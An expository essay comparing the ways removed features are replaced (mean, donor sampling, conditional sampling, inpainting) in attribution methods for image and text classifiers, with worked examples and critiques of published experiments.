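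1. Mask the pixels one at a time, least damaging first, as in the overinterpretation study, until none remain, and record the order.
2. Start from the fully masked image and restore the pixels in reverse order until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored pixels form a subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original image and search the remaining pixels for another one, until they no longer reach $\tau$ by themselves.

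The result is a collection of subsets with no pixels in common, each enough for the decision. The first step has to run to the end because the score can fall below the threshold and then recover after more pixels are removed. For one handwritten 9, stopping the first time the score fell below the threshold would have produced a needlessly large subset.

Carter and colleagues considered two strategies from the literature on missing data for replacing masked features: the mean of each feature, and hot-deck imputation, which in their usage is drawing from each feature's marginal distribution. They chose the mean, partly because sampling takes more computation. This is a serious objection because their search tries every remaining pixel to find the least damaging one to mask. For a digit with 784 pixels, repeating this until none remain takes $784 + 783 + \dots + 1 = 307{,}720$ runs of the model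 in the first step alone, and using 20 donors per run would bring that to more than six million.

They also objected that sampling gives a different explanation each time. A fixed list of donors would make the explanation repeatable, but a different list could still change it.

Their remaining argument is that the mean works as a baseline, because they wanted to explain unusual decisions and an average input should not lead to one. If the average input does reach the threshold, their method returns no subset, because they consider the decision a kind of default. Running a classifier on the mean image is an easy way to test this assumption, and Picard and colleagues' results on fully replaced images are a reason to do so.

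Carter and colleagues advised against masking with zeros because it changed the predictions more than masking with the mean did. They took this to mean that zeros are more informative to the model. Sokol and Flach interpreted a larger change the opposite way. The size of the change alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because both the lost content and the added content contribute to it.

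For text, Carter and colleagues' interpretation is probably right. Their supplement reports larger changes when a word is replaced with a vector of zeros or the symbol that pads short reviews, or is deleted. Most words also have little effect: masking a word outside their subsets had a median effect of about 0.000015, compared with 0.011 for a word inside them. The advice does not carry over directly to photographs, where zero is usually the mean colour after normalisation.

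The 2019 paper also covers DNA data, which, unlike photographs, already has a code for an unreadable value. In networks that take DNA as input, each base is a list of four numbers, one for each letter, and an unreadable base gets 0.25 for all four. Because the letters are about equally common, this is also the mean. Carter and colleagues used this code as their mask, although it never appeared in their training data because they had removed sequences with unreadable bases.

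### Ten thousand masked words

Carter and colleagues also claimed that the choice makes little practical difference, even for neural networks. Their evidence comes from a network that read beer reviews and predicted the reviewer's rating of the aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. They drew a review and one of its words at random, replaced the word, and recorded the change in the prediction. The replacement was either the mean embedding (an embedding is the list of 100 numbers that represents a word inside the network) or a random word from the vocabulary. They repeated this 10,000 times:

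| Replacement | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding | −0.00070 | 0.013 |
| Random word | −0.00074 | 0.018 |

The averages are almost identical, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the mean is a suitable mask. They ran the same comparison for ratings of appearance and palate, but not for images.

The averages are weak evidence, because positive and negative changes cancel. Two replacements could disagree about every single word and still have the same average. The standard deviations are more informative, and they differ. In terms of variance, random words produced about 1.9 times as much spread as the mean embedding. If averaging over many random words gave the same change as the mean embedding for every masked word, all the extra spread would come from the luck of the draw, and its standard deviation would be

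$$\sqrt{0.018^2 - 0.013^2} \approx 0.012 .$$

The choice of donor would then matter about as much as the choice of word to mask. This supports their view that a single random draw is a poor basis for an explanation, but it does not show whether the mean agrees with an average over many draws.

The comparison also has a design flaw. Carter and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, but they drew the random words according to how often they occur in the reviews. Their description suggests that the mean gives every word equal weight. If so, "the" counts as much in the mean as the name of a rare hop variety, though it is drawn far more often. The mean is then not the average of the drawn words, and the two replacements could disagree even for a linear model.

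### When the mean and the donors agree

The mean and the average over donors agree for a linear model, and a short calculation shows how far apart they can be otherwise. Keep the pixels $x_S$ fixed and write $g(r) = f(x_S, r)$ for the score as a function of the replacement alone. Let $\mu$ be the mean image within the removed region and $C$ the covariance matrix of the pixels there, which records how much they vary and how far they vary together. If $g$ is smooth, then near $\mu$

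$$g(r) \approx g(\mu) + \nabla g(\mu)^{\top}(r-\mu) + \tfrac12 (r-\mu)^{\top} H\,(r-\mu),$$

where $\nabla g(\mu)$ holds the slopes and the Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how the score curves. Now average over donors. The middle term vanishes because donors deviate from the mean by zero on average, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X_{\bar S})\big] - g(\mu) \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(HC) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,C_{ij}.$$

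Both drops start from the same original score $f(x)$, so this is also the amount by which the drop with the mean exceeds the drop with donors. It is zero when $f$ is linear. The calculation requires the mean image, which has its own value at each position. With a single mean colour for the whole dataset, the two drops can differ even when the model is linear.

The formula also gives different results for one donor and several. Suppose part of a network responds to texture by squaring the difference between two neighbouring pixels, $(x_i - x_j)^2$, and both pixels lie in the removed region. With the values used earlier, and the same mean for both pixels, filling them with the mean gives a response of 0, which removes the texture. Taking both pixels from a single donor gives 0.006 on average, an ordinary amount of texture, while taking them from separate donors gives 0.125, about 20 times as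 much. This difference comes from the terms with $i \neq j$, because pixels from separate donors have no covariance.

For real networks, the formula is only a rough guide to the gap. It assumes donors are close enough to the mean for the curvature there to describe the score, but real patches range from white sky to black shadow. Many networks also consist of units that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Before the final conversion into probabilities, such a network has no curvature at almost every point, so the formula predicts no gap, even though donors on different sides of a threshold can produce a large one.

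### An example with two pixels

An example with two-pixel images shows how large the disagreement can be for one image. Each pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white), with equal probability, and the two are equal in 90 per cent of images. The image to explain is $(1, 0)$, and the experimenter removes the second pixel. The mean replacement is 0.5, and a random donor supplies 0 or 1 with equal probability.

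For the linear classifier $f = x_1 - x_2$, the original score is 1. Replacing $x_2$ with its mean gives a score of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Replacing it with donor values gives a score of 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 0.5, so the drop is 0.5 with either method.

Now let the classifier detect contrast, scoring 1 if $|x_1 - x_2|$ exceeds 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The original score is again 1.

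| Replacement for the second pixel | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.5 on average | 0.5 |

The second pixel contributes nothing to the score when removed pixels are replaced with black, all of it when they are replaced with the mean, and half of it when they are replaced by marginal sampling.

With mean replacement, the result depends on how the classifier treats a grey pixel, which never occurs in the data. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 doesn't change the classifier's answer for any of the four possible images. But mean replacement leaves a contrast of 0.5, which is now above the threshold, so the drop changes from 1 to 0. Marginal sampling gives 0.5 for both thresholds, since it only uses pixel values from the data.

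A small change to the classifier also shows that equal averages, like those in the beer reviews, are weak evidence that two replacements agree on individual images. If the threshold is 0.6 when the first pixel is white and 0.4 when it is black, removing the second pixel now raises the score by an average of 0.4 over all images with either replacement. But on each of the four images, the two changes in score differ by 0.5, in opposite directions for white and black first pixels.

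Marginal sampling ignores the fact that the pixels usually match. The pixels differ in 10 per cent of the data but in half of the altered images, so the classifier's score depends largely on combinations that are rare in practice. A donor chosen to suit the white first pixel would be white nine times out of ten, and the drop would be 0.9.

### From one word to most of an image

Masking one word in a review resembles occluding a small patch of an image, because nearly everything else stays in place. A test that masks one word is therefore weak evidence about methods that remove much more. The number of terms in $\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,C_{ij}$ grows with the square of the number of removed values. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values and gives about 590,000 terms, while half of the image has 75,264 values and gives more than five billion. Many of these terms may be tiny or cancel, but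 we can't learn whether they do from a test on one word.

In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues nevertheless used the mean to replace many more pixels, calling it "presumably least informative" and citing the 2019 paper. They masked the CIFAR-10 images with it, as well as 90 per cent of each ImageNet image. Inception v3 needed, on average, only 9 per cent of an ImageNet image to reach 90 per cent confidence, and those pixels were concentrated near the borders.

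Donor images would very probably have given a different result. Filling 95 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image with pixels from one donor essentially produces the donor image with 51 pixels from the original, and a classifier would usually predict the donor's class. Averaged over many donors, the score for the original class might fall close to 0.1, its share of a ten-class dataset, although the same 51 pixels on the mean colour gave confidence near 1. Neither score is the correct one, because the mean colour tests whether the pixels suffice without competing evidence, while a donor tests whether they outweigh the evidence from another photograph. The donor test is much harder, so sufficient subsets found with donors would have to be far larger.

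### Twenty donors for every patch

Sampling also multiplies the number of runs for simpler methods. With 20 donors per patch, the occlusion example needs $20 \times 196 + 1 = 3{,}921$ runs instead of 197. Precision improves slowly as donors are added. If the scores for a patch have a standard deviation of $s$ across donors, the average over $n$ donors has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 0.15$ and 20 donors, that is about 0.034. Halving it takes 80 donors and 15,681 runs, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 225 donors and 44,101 runs. Methods that already try many random sets of regions can avoid some of these extra runs by drawing a new donor for each set, so that the same runs average over both sets and donors.

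Averaging over more donor images does not remove the effect of what the donors contain. Suppose the classifier scores a photograph at 0.90 for "dog" and the removed patch shows only carpet, which has no effect on the score. Of 20 donors, 18 fill the patch with carpet, sky or wall and leave the score at 0.90. The other two fill it with a cat's face, and the score falls to 0.40. The average is 0.85, so the carpet gets an attribution of 0.05, entirely because of the cat faces. If a tenth of the images in the dataset have a cat's face at that position, a thousand donors would give about the same result.

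Donors can also make a region seem less important than it is. Suppose the image being explained shows a dog, and the dataset contains cats and dogs. About half of the donors show a dog, and some will put another dog's head where the original was, so the score for "dog" stays high and the head's importance is underestimated. Leaving out donors of the predicted class would prevent this, but then all the remaining donors would add evidence for other classes.

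This pull towards the donor's class is strongest when the whole image is replaced. With a single donor, the altered image is then the donor's photograph, and the classifier will usually be confident about it. Averaged over the dataset, though, the score for any one of 1,000 equally common classes is about 0.001 if the classifier predicts them equally often. On average, marginal sampling therefore meets Picard and colleagues' condition that a fully replaced image should favour no class, but hardly any individual run does. With marginal sampling, the Shapley values for a class also add up to the classifier's score for this photograph minus its average score for that class.

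Sande recommends that survey offices record which donors supplied which answers to which recipients, so they can trace odd results to their source. Keeping the same record for images takes almost no extra work, because the classifier already produces a separate score for each donor. In the carpet example, the average of 0.85 suggests that the carpet contributes a little, but the 20 separate scores show that 18 donors had no effect and two are worth examining.

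## Should the replacement fit the rest of the image?

A randomly chosen donor image may put a lampshade on a dog's body. Conditional sampling draws only from content that fits the kept pixels, so when a dog's head is removed, the replacements are mostly dogs' heads with roughly matching fur and lighting.

### The exact form

Conditional sampling averages the classifier's score over every possible replacement $r$, weighting each by its probability given the kept pixels:

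$$F(x_S) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x_S)\, f(x_S, r).$$

Marginal sampling uses the same sum with $p(r)$ instead of $p(r \mid x_S)$. In the two-pixel example, a white pixel's neighbour is white nine times out of ten, so the contrast detector's average score under conditional sampling is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. This is a drop of 0.9 from the original score of 1, compared with a drop of 0.5 under marginal sampling.

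If $f(x)$ is the probability of a class given the complete image, the sum is the probability of that class given only the kept pixels, by the law of total probability. Covert and colleagues argue that no other way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The two-pixel example shows how marginal sampling violates them. With both pixels hidden, the average score over donor images is 0.1, because a tenth of all images have contrast. If we then reveal the first pixel, marginal sampling gives 0.5 whether it is white or black. The probability before the reveal should equal the average of the probabilities after it, so it should have been 0.5 rather than 0.1. Conditional sampling gives 0.1 in all three cases.

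Nobody knows $p(r \mid x_S)$ for photographs. For a two-pixel image, we could estimate it by counting images that share the kept pixel. But hiding one patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph leaves 49,920 kept pixels, and we can't expect a second photograph to match them all. In survey statistics, this would be an extreme case of an empty imputation class. Practical methods either condition on much less than $x_S$ or use a model to guess the removed pixels.

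### Colours from the same photograph

The simplest way to make the replacement fit is to take its colours from the photograph itself. *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation* (Wei, Chang and colleagues, 2018) measured how the prediction changes when one or more superpixels are unknown. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes the replacement as a single colour per superpixel, sampled from the image's colours, and calls it the conditional counterpart of the mean colour.

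If the replacement colour is drawn at random from the image's own pixels and snow covers 80 per cent of the photograph, the hidden superpixel will be filled with white about four times in five. White suits the picture better than the dataset's brownish grey, but the draw ignores position, so a patch of sky may be filled with the colour of grass. Like the image mean, the drawn colour also depends slightly on the hidden pixels.

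### Patches from a normal distribution

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used the pixels next to the gap to choose replacements. They assumed that a pixel depends mainly on its close neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. Their procedure slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the photograph. At each position, it samples the 100 pixels in the window given the 96 pixels that surround them in a patch of 14 by 14.

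The samples come from a multivariate normal distribution, for which the conditional distribution has an exact formula. Write $w$ for the hidden window and $b$ for the border, $\mu$ for the means and $\Sigma$ for the covariances. Then

$$x_w \mid x_b \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_w + \Sigma_{wb}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(x_b-\mu_b),\;\; \Sigma_{ww} - \Sigma_{wb}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{bw}\big).$$

Suppose a hidden pixel has one neighbour, and the brightness of each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. If the neighbour's brightness is 0.8, the formula gives the hidden pixel an expected brightness of $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.785$ and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Marginal sampling would draw the hidden pixel's brightness from a distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, regardless of the neighbour's brightness.

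Zintgraf and colleagues ran the classifier on ten samples per window and averaged the class probabilities. They measured the change in evidence, in bits, as the difference in the base-2 logarithm of the odds. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the odds fall from 9 to about 1.2, a loss of about 2.9 bits. The windows overlap, so each pixel's attribution is the average over all windows that contain it.

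Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional sampling with marginal sampling. With conditional sampling, the heat maps for an ostrich and a saxophone concentrated more on the object, while marginal sampling also highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They report the same tendency throughout their experiments, but they compared the heat maps visually, without scores. A heat map that concentrates more on the object may still misrepresent what the classifier relies on.

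The method is slow. A 224 by 224 image has 46,225 window positions, so taking ten samples at each position requires 462,250 runs of the network. Zintgraf and colleagues report average times per image of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a normal distribution describes natural images poorly and that a narrow border lacks the context of the whole picture. For example, a border containing four rows of fur doesn't show whether the gap should contain an eye.

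The assumption that position doesn't matter is also unreliable for medical scans, where every brain sits in roughly the same place. Zintgraf and colleagues added coarse position information for brain scans of HIV patients and healthy people, and found the heat maps slightly easier to interpret. Their classifier was right only 69.3 per cent of the time, and they don't claim the results are medically valid.

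Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, adapted the idea to video, where the cost is even higher. They approximate the classifier by a straight line around the original input, using its gradient $\nabla f(x)$. The average drop then becomes

$$\nabla f(x)_{\bar S}^{\top}\,(x_{\bar S} - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the sampled replacements. One run forwards and one backwards through the network give the gradient for every region. But only $\bar r$ remains in the formula, so the variety of the samples no longer has any effect, just as the mean and the donors agree for a linear model. The approximation also assumes that the replacement changes the input very little, which is hardly true when it removes a face.

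### Inpainting

Inpainting fills a hole in a picture so that the filling blends into its surroundings. The classical algorithm in Blücher and colleagues' comparison, published by Telea in 2004, uses the surrounding pixel values and no trained network. It produces one filling rather than a distribution over possible fillings. In the two-pixel example, the best single guess for the hidden pixel is white, which gives a drop of 1 instead of 0.9. That difference is small, but a single guess can't represent both possibilities when a gap could hold either a dog's head or the sofa behind it.

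Generative inpainting fills removed pixels using a neural network that has learned from many photographs what tends to appear where. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses such a network in a search for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's decision when the network fills in everything else. Each pixel starts with a 0.5 probability of being hidden. The search repeatedly samples masks from these probabilities, fills the hidden parts, runs the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities to raise the classifier's score while keeping fewer pixels. Searching one photograph took about a minute on a single graphics processor.

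Chang and colleagues ran the search with six replacements on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet classifier. They reported two measures, and lower is better on both. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the highlighted pixels failed to match an annotated box around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped the image to the highlighted box, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The metric is $\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$, where $a$ is the box's share of the image area and $p$ is the class probability on the crop, so small boxes that the classifier recognises get low scores.

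| Replacement | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (generative) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention GAN (generative) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest inpainter, a generative adversarial network (GAN), was the best of the six on one measure and the worst on the other. A centred box covering half the picture had a localisation error of only 46.9 per cent. Chang and colleagues answer that their search selects a few informative pixels, sometimes in the surroundings, so the result need not match a box that people drew around the whole object. That is reasonable, since a classifier may recognise a goose by its head, but it also means that localisation error can't be used to distinguish a good explanation that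 uses few pixels from a bad explanation.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) removed everything except the birds from 50 photographs and used an inpainter to fill in the rest. The inpainter added feathers and beaks to the backgrounds. A small kept region may therefore seem sufficient partly because the inpainter has added bird features elsewhere in the image. The saliency metric does not have this problem because it uses crops of the original photograph.

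They therefore used the inpainter the other way round, to remove objects. In 1,000 bird photographs they filled the outline of the bird in four ways and tested whether Inception-v3 still gave the right answer:

| Filling of the bird's outline | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes more of the bird than blur or grey does. The photographs support this, because a grey fill leaves the bird's outline visible, while the inpainter erases it by continuing the background across the hole. Judging by the accuracy figures alone, noise would be the better choice, but it leaves the bird's shape visible.

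Their main experiment put the inpainter into three attribution methods: occlusion with a sliding patch of 29 by 29 pixels, LIME with 50 superpixels, and MP2, their own version of Fong and Vedaldi's search for the smallest region whose blurring destroys the prediction. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Each pair of figures gives the result with the original replacement first (grey for occlusion and LIME, blur for MP2) and with inpainting second:

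| Method | Localisation error | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.200 → 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.136 → 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.153 → 0.131 |

Inpainting improved all six results, though the localisation gain for MP2 amounts to about seven photographs. The deletion results are more persuasive because that test set pixels to zero instead of inpainting them, so the inpainted explanations did not benefit from using the same replacement as the test. The differences are still modest, given that random attributions scored 0.208.

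The altered images explain part of the improvement. Agarwal and Nguyen classified 100,000 of LIME's partly grey images, made from 200 photographs. Just three labels, jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom), accounted for about 20.5 per cent of the results. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly. In a separate test on 1,000 photographs, a grey patch of 53 by 53 pixels placed outside the object's box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. Some of that change may occur because the patch hides background that helps the classifier, but the difference between the two averages comes from the replacement.

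LIME's heat maps also changed less between random seeds when the inpainter filled in the removed pixels. The advantage was greatest for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, but grey filling gave more stable maps on most images of birds and medium-sized objects.

### When the inpainter paints the object back

An inpainter can undo the removal. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier recognises a freight car in a photograph with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car reduces this to 0.391. An inpainter instead fills in the missing part based on the rest of the car, and the probability falls less. Agarwal and Nguyen count this as a strength, since the probability then drops substantially only when the whole car disappears. But the classifier may well have relied on the hidden part, for which the inpainter has supplied a substitute.

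Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.90 whenever a dog's head is visible and 0.40 when it is not. We hide the head, and the inpainter paints a new head in 90% of samples. The average score is $0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.85$, so the head gets an attribution of only $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$, although the score would fall by 0.50 if no head were visible.

If a dog's head is removed, a better inpainter is more likely to fill the gap with another dog's head, because that is what the rest of the body predicts. The head can then seem unimportant even if the classifier relies on it. Zintgraf and colleagues say that with conditional sampling, a region must both matter to the class and be hard to predict from its neighbours to get a high weight. They expected better generative models to give predictable pixels even less weight, and they welcomed this.

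The same ambiguity affects tests of the replacement. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and treated a high remaining class probability as a sign of good filling. Blücher and colleagues judged a replacement more reliable if the original class kept its score as random superpixels were removed, and diffusion inpainting scored highest. An inpainter does well on both measures if it leaves the remaining evidence undisturbed, which is what we want, but also if it repaints the evidence that was meant to be removed.

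Hiding the whole object at once helps because the inpainter then has no visible part to extend. As with donor images, the separate scores are also more informative than their average. In the dog example, the one sample without a head stands out with a score of 0.40.

### Cancer and healthy tissue

In some medical images, one can specify what the gap should contain. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, worked with microscope images of lymph nodes, some containing breast cancer. They trained their inpainter only on healthy tissue, so it fills a hidden tumour with healthy tissue. The replacement comes from roughly $p(r \mid x_S, \text{healthy})$ instead of $p(r \mid x_S)$, under which the most likely filling would often be more tumour.

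The inpainter is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. To fill a gap, the procedure starts with noise there. At every step, it denoises the gap, pastes the kept pixels around it with a matching amount of noise added, and partly repeats the step so that the gap and its surroundings blend better. The network doesn't need retraining for gaps of different shapes.

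Afshar and colleagues used the inpainter to compare seven methods that produce heat maps. They tested them on 100 image patches containing tumour, using a ResNet50 classifier with an accuracy of 98.62 per cent. For each heat map, they replaced the highlighted areas in four stages, from most to least important, and recorded how the probability of "tumour" changed. They used the results to rank the seven methods, then compared this ranking with a reference ranking based on how well each heat map overlapped with the annotated tumour.

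With inpainting, five of the seven methods (71 per cent) had the same position in both rankings. With the other replacements, which included black, the mean colour and blur, at most three did. Methods were off by an average of 0.29 positions with inpainting and 0.86 to 1.14 with the others.

The reference ranking is too uncertain to support much of this. Five of the seven methods have overlap scores between 0.6439 and 0.6482, and 100 images can hardly establish their order. Only Full-Grad, first with 0.6896, and Eigen-CAM, last with 0.4257, are clearly separated from the rest. Every replacement tested ranked those two correctly, so the advantage of inpainting depends entirely on the order of the five nearly tied methods. Overlap with the tumour is also an imperfect reference, because a classifier may recognise cancer partly from the surrounding tissue.

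As further evidence that the inpainted images look realistic, Afshar and colleagues report that inpainting changed the images about half as much as blur did, on a measure of perceived difference (0.038 against 0.070 after the first stage). But they measured the difference from the original, cancerous image, so an inpainter that restored the tumour perfectly would have scored zero, the best possible result.

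I find the design more convincing than the ranking. Replacing a tumour with healthy tissue gives the altered image a definite meaning, and an inpainter that has never seen a tumour is unlikely to paint one. The photograph of a dog has no such obvious replacement for the head, since the gap could be filled with the sofa, a different animal or a dog facing away.

### Conditioning or intervening?

Researchers disagree about whether conditional sampling is the right goal, even with a perfect inpainter. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for it on the grounds that splicing two images together is justified only if the features are independent. Otherwise, splicing produces inputs off the "data manifold", the region of possible inputs where realistic images lie, and the explanation then depends on how the model treats images it will never receive. The paper illustrates this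 with handwritten digits whose missing pixels are filled in from other digits.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal sampling. They rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. If we observe a white pixel, we can infer that its neighbour is probably white too, but we learn nothing about the neighbour by setting the pixel to white ourselves. An experimenter who feeds altered images to a classifier is setting values, so they argue that the hidden features should keep their unconditional distribution. Much of the software for Shapley values already did this as an approximation to conditional sampling, and Janzing and colleagues think that efforts to bring it closer to conditional sampling were a mistake.

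The practical consequence is that conditional sampling can give credit to pixels that the classifier ignores. Keep the two-pixel images, which match in 90 per cent of cases, but let the classifier simply return the second pixel, $f = x_2$. The image to explain is $(1, 1)$, and each pixel can be visible or hidden:

| Visible pixels | Score, marginal sampling | Score, conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
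| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of the first pixel averages the effect of revealing it before the second and the effect of revealing it afterwards. With marginal sampling both effects are zero. With conditional sampling,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(0.9 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.9)\big] = 0.3,$$

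where marginal sampling gives 0 and 0.5. The classifier never reads the first pixel, yet that pixel gets two fifths of the credit because it helps to predict the second.

Occlusion avoids this error. Removing only the first pixel gives no drop under either kind of sampling, because $f$ doesn't depend on it. But conditional sampling creates a different problem for occlusion, because removing only the second pixel gives a drop of 0.1 instead of 0.5, even though the classifier uses only that pixel. In a photograph, unused regions get credit when LIME or Shapley values hide many regions together. If the classifier uses only the dog's head, the inpainter can still paint a head when the body is visible, so the body gets credit for the result.

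Any replacement chosen without regard to the kept pixels, including a fixed colour such as grey, gives the first pixel zero credit. The argument about credit is therefore not a reason to prefer donor images to grey.

The appeal of conditional sampling is easier to see if we change the example so that the two pixels always match. Then $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give identical answers on every image that occurs, and conditional sampling gives each pixel 0.25 for both classifiers. Marginal sampling gives the full 0.5 to whichever pixel the classifier reads, but it can tell the classifiers apart only by running them on a white pixel beside a black one, which never happens in the data. Whether this is a fault depends on whether we want to know how the classifier works inside or only how it behaves on ordinary images. If a faulty camera later breaks the match between the pixels, the two classifiers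 will give different answers, and only marginal sampling will have shown beforehand that they read different pixels.

In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) argue that marginal sampling makes explanations sensitive to the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, and that conditional sampling makes them depend too heavily on the data distribution. They keep the intervention but evaluate the model only on inputs that lie on the data manifold. For photographs, this requires deciding which altered images are realistic enough to count, which brings back some of the difficulty of modelling images.

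*cc-Shapley* (2026) also defines a feature's importance by intervening on the other features, but it explains an outcome in the world rather than a classifier's score. The quantities this requires are harder to learn from data than ordinary conditional averages, so the paper computes them from a causal model of how the features produce one another. We rarely have such a model for pixels. The pixels of a dog's ear and nose are related because both come from the dog, not because one set causes the other.

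Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation, and I think they are right. Suppose a hospital's scans have a printed label in the corner, and the label often accompanies cancer. An engineer who wants to know whether the classifier uses the label should avoid conditional sampling with Shapley values, because it can give the label credit for the tumour's effect. A pathologist who wants to know which parts of a scan carry information about cancer may want the label to get credit even if this classifier ignores it.

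## How much does the replacement change an explanation, and can the model be made to ignore it?

Two-pixel examples can show that replacements disagree, but not how much the disagreement matters for a working classifier. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and coined the term "missingness bias". They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

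### A grid of black squares

Jain and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed them in three orders: at random, most salient first, and least salient first. They used saliency from a ResNet-50 as a rough guide to what was in the foreground. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet and left them out of the calculation for the transformer.

With half of the patches black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The network was classifying the added black squares, which do resemble a crossword when scattered.

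The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The transformer's predictions took much longer to change, and they usually changed to a related class.

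Replacing pixels with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and it helped partly because it removed less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed. Very large patches also reduced the bias. The same pattern appeared in ResNet-18, VGG-16, Inception v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks.

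Nearly all the altered images that LIME feeds to the ResNet fall in the affected range, where the network's answer has little to do with the photograph. If LIME hides each of the 196 patches with a probability of one half, an altered image loses 98 patches on average, with a standard deviation of 7. An image that lost fewer than a quarter of its patches would be more than seven standard deviations below that average.

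LIME could still work under these conditions because Jain and colleagues fitted it to the logit of the original class, the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The logit for "flatworm" may rise and fall with the right patches even when "crossword puzzle" has the highest score.

### Eight colours, 28 comparisons

To test whether the replacement colour changes the explanation, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours. They set each of red, green and blue to its minimum or maximum, which gives black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. Each explanation used 1,000 altered images. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the $k$ highest-scoring patches by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either.

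For the ResNet, explanations made with two different replacement colours agreed barely more than two random explanations would. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about $20 \times 20 / 196 \approx 2$ patches, which gives a similarity of about $2/38 \approx 0.05$. If the sets shared half of their patches, the similarity would be $10/30 \approx 0.33$.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. LIME estimates 196 coefficients from 1,000 altered images, so even two runs with the same colour would not agree perfectly. Repeating a run with the same colour would show how much of the disagreement the colour itself causes. The eight colours are also extreme. Black is the only common choice among them, and grey is not included.

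Jain and colleagues then tested the explanations by removing the top-ranked patches and counting how often the prediction changed. They compared four rankings: the network's own LIME explanation, one from an identical network with a different random start, one from the transformer, and a random one. On the ResNet, removing patches by any of the four rankings changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. Explanations from Fong and Vedaldi's search for important regions also did no better than random.

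This test can't show whether LIME's explanations of the ResNet were good. It blacks out patches, and if almost any set of black patches changes the prediction, a good ranking of patches won't score much better than a bad one. Jain and colleagues attribute the tie mainly to bias in the test.

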